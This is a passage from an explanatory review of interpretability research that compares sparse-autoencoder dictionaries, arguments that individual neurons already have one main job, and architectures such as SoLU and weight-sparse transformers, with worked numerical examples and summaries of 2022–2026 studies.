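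Neel Nanda, who was not part of the team, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and also found that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable. About 92% of them were spread over more than ten neurons, and only 4% corresponded well to a single neuron. Superposition would produce this pattern, but so would features that merely fail to line up with the neurons.

### Models with several layers

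Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) independently reached similar results at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Training each SAE took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

They measured interpretability with a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. GPT-4 reads a few passages that strongly activate the latent and writes a description. GPT-3.5 then uses this description to predict the latent's activity, token by token, on ten other passages, half of them strongly activating and half random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity. These are the scores of the first five latents in one dictionary for Pythia-70M, in arbitrary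 order and so not hand-picked:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| the number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The scores are modest, averaging about 0.3. The highest-scoring description combines the number 5 with people's names, which is hardly a single concept. A description of a mixture can score well because the score measures how well the description predicts when the latent fires.

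Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 units of each kind and found SAE latents far more interpretable than the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, or directions from two standard statistical techniques, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). But the advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 of the small model, the latents did about as well as ICA, and in the last layer they were barely better than the alternatives. SAEs may work less well in late layers, or the units there may be best described by their effect on what the model writes, which the scoring method does not measure.

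In the paper's appendix, SAEs with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions were about as interpretable per latent as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Interpretable latents alone therefore do not show superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The better argument for superposition is that larger SAEs keep adding equally interpretable latents that explain more of the activations.

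Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the model's behaviour. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on a second version with Vanessa in Bob's place and copied the values of selected latents from that run into the first. Copying a few latents brought the predictions closer to those for the Vanessa sentence than copying the same number of PCA directions did. The information that decides the answer was concentrated in fewer latents than PCA directions, as we would expect if latents are closer to the units the model uses.

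### Claude 3 Sonnet

Both sets of experiments used very small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and many latents in the largest SAE were never active. The training loss fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power, so they could plan the largest run from smaller ones.

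The best-known latent from this work, number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, and it responds more weakly to other bridges, monuments and sights in San Francisco. When the researchers gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages such as Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, this latent was the most active on average in each language. It also fired on photographs of the bridge, even though the SAE had seen only activations from text. A unit that detected the words "Golden Gate" would not have responded this way to the other languages or the photographs.

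Templeton and colleagues then held the latent at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered questions. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had labelled the latent based only on what activates it, so its effect on behaviour is further evidence that the label is correct.

Such labels can be tested more strictly, as the researchers did with one latent from the smallest dictionary. It fires on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python program, so it could be detecting typing errors, Python, or that particular string. It also fired on the same misspelling in two other programming languages, but not in directions written in ordinary English. It fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions too, which contain no spelling mistake. The researchers concluded that it represents errors in code, though perhaps not all of them. Turning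 the latent up on a correct program made the model report a nonexistent error. Turning it down on the faulty program made the model give the output that the program would have produced without the mistake.

Another latent responds to functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function that adds. The researchers activated it while the model was predicting the output of a program that multiplied 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. This is hard to explain by a pattern in the text, which contained a multiplication sign.

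These are selected cases out of millions. Templeton and colleagues also compared a random subset of the latents in the smallest dictionary with all the neurons in the preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the SAE had not simply rediscovered neurons. They then had Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model, describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predict their activity. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average.

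This second comparison assumes that the descriptions accurately capture what the neurons do, which defenders of neurons dispute. The evidence about the latents is also incomplete. The researchers could check that the concept is usually present when a latent fires, but they had trouble measuring how often the latent fires when the concept is present, because nobody has an unbiased collection of relevant text for most concepts. The translated sentences about the bridge were a basic check of this for one latent. An auditor who relies on a latent to detect something needs it to avoid missing cases at least as much as to avoid false alarms.

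OpenAI did a similar project within weeks. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, using activations from 40 billion tokens. They drew up 61 yes-or-no classification tasks for features they expected the model to represent, such as sentiment or the language of a text, and tested how well the best single latent could do each one. In experiments on GPT-2 small, dictionaries with more latents generally did better. On GPT-4, the best latents did better than single coordinates of the residual stream.

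### Open dictionaries since 2024

The 2023 and 2024 results are about models that are now old, and outside researchers could never examine the activations of Claude and GPT-4. Since then, companies have released large collections of SAEs for models that anyone can download and run.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's five Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Each layer has separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing latents, has more than 64 million from this release. Some come from transcoders, which approximate the computation of an MLP layer instead of rebuilding a vector as SAEs do.

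In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Team followed with *Qwen-Scope*, a set of TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. It contains 544 SAEs, counting each layer and setting separately, with about 37 million latents in total. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* provides an SAE for the largest language model among these releases, Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters.

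These collections cover more layers and models than the earlier ones, but their individual dictionaries are much smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The widest dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have about a million latents, and the widest in Qwen-Scope have about 128,000. The Gemma team does not suggest using its widest dictionaries for most purposes. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 latents for finding the features behind a particular behaviour. The totals also overstate the number of different concepts, because SAEs for neighbouring layers often learn the same ones.

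Developers can use such a collection to change a model's output, as the Qwen Team's examples show. One of the team's models sometimes slipped into Chinese when answering questions in English. The team ranked the latents by their activity on a faulty answer, and one for Chinese text stood out. When they suppressed it, the model answered entirely in English. In another example, they increased the activity of a latent for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern Chinese story in the classical style.

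## Second view: most neurons already have one main job

People wouldn't need to train SAEs if they could interpret neurons directly. For a decade, the evidence suggested that they couldn't. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. By 2023, Bricken and colleagues had concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding".

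In 2026 several groups re-examined individual neurons and reached the more hopeful conclusion that most have one main job, though none of the groups claims that every neuron has exactly one meaning. They argue that earlier researchers missed these main jobs because they had weak tools and gave too much weight to faint activations.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many units it takes to reproduce one piece of a model's behaviour. The team, from the non-profit lab Transluce and Stanford University, chose subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 459,000 neurons. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. The researchers took the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs and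 looked for a small circuit that preserves it:

1. Run the model on pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent".
2. Estimate each unit's contribution. Multiply the change in its activation between the two sentences by the effect that a small change in this activation has on the score difference.
3. Keep the units with the largest contributions as the circuit, and fix all the others at their average activations.
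4. On new sentences, check how much of the score difference remains. Then do the reverse: fix only the circuit's units at their averages, and check that almost nothing remains.

Suppose the score difference is 5 in the intact model and 0.5 when every unit is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 4.7, it preserves (4.7 − 0.5) / (5 − 0.5) = 93% of the behaviour. If the model without the circuit gives 0.7, the rest of the network accounts for 0.2 / 4.5 = 4%. A perfect circuit would score 100% and 0%. About 200 neurons came close to that, and a circuit of roughly 100 was enough to control the verb. Circuits of SAE latents were no smaller than circuits of neurons.

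Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, which Arora and colleagues trace to two choices of method. Previous studies had represented the neurons by the MLP layer's output, the list of numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Each of those numbers blends the contributions of thousands of neurons, and the output has no privileged basis. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. The remaining gap came from how contributions were estimated. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the model's sensitivity over several steps between the two sentences and is noisy in deep models. The team's alternative, RelP, computes the sensitivity once, in a copy of the model with its nonlinear operations replaced by linear ones that match them on that input. The final check still uses the original model.

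In the same paper, Arora and colleagues study how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The tracing method picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An Anthropic team had earlier found the same six groups in a different model, using transcoders instead of neurons. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" neurons, Llama named the capital of another state. Steering the "state" group was the only intervention that left the top answer unchanged. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

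The group names don't accurately describe every neuron in the groups. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron to words ending in "un". The other 234 neurons are also part of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for people to interpret easily.

A small circuit also doesn't show that its neurons have one meaning. A neuron that helps to choose between "is" and "are" might also fire on Korean text and HTTP requests, and a test made of short English sentences would not reveal it. Researchers have to check what a neuron fires on across varied text to find out whether it has one main job. The experiment does establish that anyone tracing a particular behaviour can start from the neurons without losing sparsity.

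### Neurons that grow by small steps

Nick Cammarata makes the broadest claim about neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped present the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 as polysemantic. He now thinks that was a misreading, and that the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), describes how Cammarata reached this conclusion. The old images of whiskers and fur came from feature visualization, which tends to drift towards cats and dogs, whatever the neuron detects, because they are so common in the training photographs. He constrained the technique to follow the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at what suppresses the neuron. Pointed fox faces, flames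 and V-shaped jets of water activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. The flames and water jets are good evidence because they have nothing to do with cats or cars.

In the other famous case, a car feature seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. According to Leiphone, these neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, and they feed later circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that nothing later in the network uses the supposed hidden combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

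Instead of superposition, he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts training with a narrow job and extends it to related cases, then to cases related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then expanded to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would probably call it polysemantic.

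Both accounts allow a neuron to respond to things that look unrelated, but they predict different combinations. Under superposition, knowing one of a neuron's features tells you almost nothing about the others, whereas under recursive generalization each new response must be related to an earlier one. Researchers can observe these steps by saving copies of the model during training. Without those copies, the idea could explain any combination, because a long enough chain can connect any two things. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that responds first to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Even if every step is sensible, an auditor still has to interpret a neuron that responds to both flowers and broccoli.

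Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He applied later improvements in network design, without changing the model's size or training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally interpretable. The smaller versions had less specific neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for different kinds of car.

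He also tried to force superposition by shrinking one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. All ten neurons remained interpretable but became more general, and one replaced ten separate curve detectors. This test is weaker than it looks, because superposition theory would not predict much sharing in this layer either. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, only rare features shared dimensions, and curves are common in photographs.

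The evidence for language models so far comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Unlike ReLU neurons, neurons in current models can have negative activations. Each neuron computes two sums from the residual stream, passes one through a gate whose output is near zero unless the sum is high enough, and multiplies that output by the other sum. If the gate gives 2 and the other sum is −3, the activation is −6, and the neuron subtracts six times its fixed pattern from the residual stream. Positive and negative activations therefore have opposite effects, so it is reasonable to describe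 them separately. But counting poles instead of neurons is more generous. A neuron that detects legal text with positive activations and recipes with negative ones counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81% of neurons have two clean poles.

Cammarata says that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

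### Strong activations and weak ones

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, followed nearly four weeks later with measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations on each token and ablated the other 92.2%. The model's loss, which measures prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

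This matters because neurons look most mixed when they fire faintly. Tigges and colleagues find that a neuron exerts most of its influence in the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activation range, where they can also describe it most precisely. If the rest of the range hardly affects the output, someone interpreting the neuron can ignore most of the mixing. The 2.9% is an average, though, and the damage could be larger on a few unusual texts.

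They then asked what the network uses each neuron for, rather than what the neuron responds to. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later ones used it, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. By this standard, a neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated topics can still have one job if the network handles those topics in the same way. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

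Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a short description of it, which they checked in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. The alternatives were random texts, which even a vague description would often rule out.
- **Simulation.** The second model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. Where activations are high, putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
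- **Writing new text.** From the description alone, a model wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most impressive, because a description that only summarised a few examples would be unlikely to lead to something that activates the neuron more strongly than all of them. But it tests only strong activations. It also shows only that the description names something that activates the neuron, and other things may activate it too.

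### What a neuron adds to the model's output

Researchers can also label a neuron by its effects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) starts from the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. Many kinds of text may activate a neuron, but it can only add this vector or its reverse.

They read the vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in the model's output changes when each number in the residual stream at a given layer changes slightly. The table is different for every text because the later layers are nonlinear, so the J-lens averages the tables from many token positions into one fixed table per layer. Multiplying a vector by this table estimates which tokens the vector makes more likely. In an invented example with two numbers in the stream, the row for "Paris" is (2,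 1) and the row for "soup" is (−1, 3). A neuron whose vector is (3, −1) then scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 for "Paris" and 3 × (−1) − 1 × 3 = −6 for "soup", so it pushes the model towards "Paris".

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy sensitivities, which corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations into clusters, computes a table for each cluster and combines the tables with learned weights. These weights mostly discard the bad clusters.

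Using the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were more scattered, so the researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

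The 1% figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%. It covers what a neuron adds on one occasion, so a neuron could pass while doing unrelated work on different occasions. One of Shone and Dunlap's example neurons adds the token "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for a Gospel writer. The lens also describes everything in tokens, so it may poorly describe a neuron that passes on something no word captures. Still, the result somewhat weakens the older objection that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because different inputs can call for the same output. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) try out neurons for detecting harmful text, steering and auditing.

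### Why the ratings of 2023 were so low

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, the rater in the study by Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14. The gap between those results and 90% is far too large to safely attribute to improvement in the models alone, and at least four things changed.

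The models have changed since the earlier studies. The OpenAI project studied GPT-2, released in 2019, and Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Current models have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so each neuron can have a narrower job. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs also encourage sparsity, since gates can keep a neuron inactive and a router leaves most experts unused.

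Tools also improved. In 2023, a language model wrote one description from a few passages. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used can make a guess, write new text to test it, and revise it.

Standards for judging neurons by their weak activations have become more lenient. Many neurons show extra meanings at low activations, and Bricken and colleagues counted this as evidence against neurons having a single meaning. Cammarata and Tigges would largely agree that these extra meanings exist, but would give them less weight.

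The OpenAI descriptions covered only what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap point out that an automated description of their "John" neuron, based only on what activates it, does not mention John. This limitation explains less of the low score in the study by Bricken and colleagues, because their rater also considered each unit's effect on the output.

Because all of this changed together, the difference between the old and new percentages does not show how much cleaner neurons have become. Retrained InceptionV1 is the clearest case where the network itself improved, but it is a vision model.

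### More neurons per token in larger models

The sparsity figure of Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the rise in loss at the same 2.9%, rather than fixing the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold. The other families of dense models, which have no experts and use every neuron on every token, show the same trend less strongly:

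| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The study's title is stronger than its data justify. The study did not label any neurons, so all 286,000 could still have exactly one meaning each; inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% claim separately. The numbers do undermine the hope that sparsity will keep the reading manageable, and they weaken the case for ignoring faint activations. In the largest Gemma 3 model, discarding fewer than four-fifths of the activations raises the loss by 2.9%, compared with the 92.2% that Tigges and colleagues discarded.

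Part of that gap arises because Tigges and colleagues didn't count the neurons in their model's shared expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. With those neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12% for the same loss.

Expert routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly program code has little chance to respond to anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of the selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied may be different, since its choice of expert depends much less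 on which token it is processing.

### Combinations of neurons

Even perfect labels for single neurons would not explain how neurons work together. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) looked for groups of neurons that are active together and found that the groups for related concepts overlap. The days of the week share a core set of neurons, and each day also has some neurons of its own. A core neuron has a clear job, but the model represents "Tuesday" with a combination of core neurons and neurons specific to that day. This resembles the distributed representations that Hinton and colleagues described in the 1980s, and differs from both the arbitrary packing of superposition and a scheme with one neuron per concept.

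In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) offers a way to reconcile the evidence that most neurons have one main job with the success of SAEs. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. The stream needs much more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. Superposition everywhere would also create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than superposition saved. She also notes that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into parts found fewer working parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. With superposition, one would expect more.

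If she is right, the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and many of the open collections were applied to the right part of the model, because they decompose the residual stream. The one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues is harder for her to explain, because its SAE was trained on the MLP neurons and found latents far clearer than any of those neurons.

### Replies, and texts that remain to be tried

Several researchers responded to the essay in October, before the November papers appeared. *MIT Technology Review* collected their views, which Newsroom America (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update on the state of the field. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His estimate is compatible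 with the 90% figure, because labelling each neuron falls far short of explaining what the network computes with them. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that the importance of combinations of neurons is still an open question.

More generally, interpretability methods can find meaning where there is none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to detect social emotions in a dead salmon. An agent that keeps revising its description until it fits has many chances to make this mistake. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline, and checking descriptions against new text offers some further protection.

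The amount of protection depends on the text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the Goodfire results are based on, because safety work needs explanations that hold on unfamiliar input. The post proposes trying random strings of words, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, odd tokens known to make models misbehave, system prompts that set a model's instructions, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards. An explanation would pass the test if it told an auditor more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

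## Third view: models should be built with single-meaning units

The retrained vision model in Cammarata's essay became readable as a side effect of newer design choices. Supporters of the third view want to make such choices on purpose. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that interpretability researchers are in an unusual position because they can also design the architecture of the models they are trying to reverse-engineer. If two designs predict text equally well and only one has readable neurons, developers could train that one and would not need to extract features afterwards.

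### An activation function that favours single neurons

The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the nonlinear function in the MLP layers. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, while SoLU makes the neurons compete. It uses softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with by far the largest shares going to the largest numbers. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share:

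SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Suppose a layer has four neurons and a feature is represented by an input vector of length 4. If the feature sits on one neuron, the input is (4, 0, 0, 0) and the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If it is spread evenly, the input is (2, 2, 2, 2), which also has length 4. Each neuron's share is then a quarter, so the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. The feature loses about 5% of its strength on one neuron and 75% when spread across four, so training tends to move features onto single neurons.

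Elhage and colleagues trained language models of 1 to 64 layers with and without SoLU. Three of the researchers then spent a minute or two on each of several hundred neurons, without knowing which model it came from, and judged whether one rule covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, which has 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. They sampled 60 neurons from each model, so the difference is about five neurons and could be chance. The researchers did make progress in early layers, where they had previously understood almost nothing. They found three separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

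Models using SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activation vector to a standard size. This partly undoes the effect of SoLU. When a token activates only features spread across many neurons, SoLU shrinks the vector and the LayerNorm enlarges it again. The team suspects that superposition survives this way, in activations too weak to appear among a neuron's strongest examples. In an informal, unblinded check of a neuron for the words "left" and "right", one author found that its weak activations fell on unrelated text much more often after the LayerNorm than before it.

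This could be worse for an auditor than an ordinary model, because the clean neurons give a false sense of having seen everything. Tigges and colleagues could argue for ignoring faint activations because these had little effect in the model they studied, but a LayerNorm after SoLU can make them matter. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. When a design favours clean strong activations, an auditor can learn little from them about the rest of a neuron's range.

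### Equal loss, different neurons

A network can also become more monosemantic without any change to its architecture. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 synthetic features, each present one time in 64, into 64 numbers. They then trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover the features. They switched on one feature at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature supplied over 99.9% of its total activation.

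Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In this setting, then, good performance did not require mixed neurons, and training had reached one of several equally good solutions.

The monosemantic neurons all had a moderately negative constant in their sums, which stops a neuron from firing unless its feature is clearly present. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every constant at about −1. At that value no neuron fires and the network cannot learn, so they let the constants rise slowly towards zero until the neurons began to fire. The resulting networks had up to about one monosemantic neuron per feature, whatever the learning rate, and about 65 mixed ones.

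The method works best when neurons are plentiful. With more than 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly better than the polysemantic ones, but with 256 to 512 they did slightly worse. More neurons need more computation, and cutting connections at random to reduce it raised the loss substantially. The inputs also have to be sparse. Once a typical input contained about 128 features, twice the 64 numbers available to store them, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

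### Why a mixed neuron can predict better

A year later, Jermyn co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, which abandoned this approach for language models. Bricken and colleagues had found mixed neurons even in models that could activate only one neuron at a time, and explained the result with an example small enough to work out by hand.

A model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Each input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. The loss is cross-entropy, which language models are trained to minimize. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

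- **The neuron fires on A alone.** When it fires, the model is certain and the loss is 0. When it doesn't, three tokens remain possible, each with probability 1/3, and the loss is ln 3. The average is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- **The neuron fires on A and B.** Two tokens are always possible, each with probability 1/2, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The mixed neuron gives the lower loss because a yes-or-no signal carries the most information when it divides the cases evenly. For the same reason, "Is it alive?" is a better first question in a guessing game than "Is it a heron?". Superposition does not explain this result, since there is only one neuron and the features never occur together.

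The result changes if the model has to output 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and its loss is the squared error:

| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A alone | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The two neurons have the same loss under squared error. Jermyn and colleagues trained their networks on squared error, which helps explain why single-meaning neurons didn't increase the loss. SAEs are also trained on squared error, so Bricken and colleagues think the problem need not arise in their dictionaries.

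The example assumes that the four features are equally common. If A were more common and the other three shared the remainder equally, the clean neuron would do better once A made up more than 40% of inputs. Hardly any property of text is that common, so dropping this assumption changes little for real models.

The shortage of neurons matters more. Three neurons could represent A, B and C, with D indicated when none of them fires, and the loss would be zero even though each neuron had only one meaning. Mixing helps only if the model has too few neurons to track its features separately. The case for mixing is stronger if neurons aren't assumed to be binary, because a single neuron with four levels of activation could signal all four features perfectly.

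Bricken and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. Their example supports this conclusion for models with too few neurons, but it doesn't show how much mixing of meanings a good design could remove.

### Cutting the connections

A later attempt limits how many of a model's weights can be nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

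Limiting the number of nonzero weights means each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units. The limit also makes the stream's own coordinates worth interpreting, because the model would need far more nonzero weights than the limit allows if it were written in most other coordinate systems.

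To test the models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it with all other units held at their average activations. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

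The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron fires on an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. A second neuron's value is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. If this account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and cause the model to make a mistake. Such lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs, tested on the whole model, is better evidence for the account than a neat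 diagram of the circuit.

The sparse models still have mixed units. Some units in the quotation-mark circuit have one meaning across the training data and others do not, and in circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often spread over several units that also represent other things. Weight sparsity therefore weakens the argument of Bricken and colleagues, but the argument still applies. If each feature and each token has its own coordinate, a neuron that fires on A and B needs two connections in and two out, while a neuron for A alone needs one of each, so a mixed neuron uses more of the limited number of nonzero weights. A designer can also add neurons without adding nonzero weights, which eases the shortage of neurons that makes mixing useful. But the models are still trained on cross-entropy. Gao and colleagues do not know whether a little superposition is always advantageous or whether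 much wider models would eliminate it.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because graphics chips are built for dense matrices. The researchers also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train a special model a downside, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

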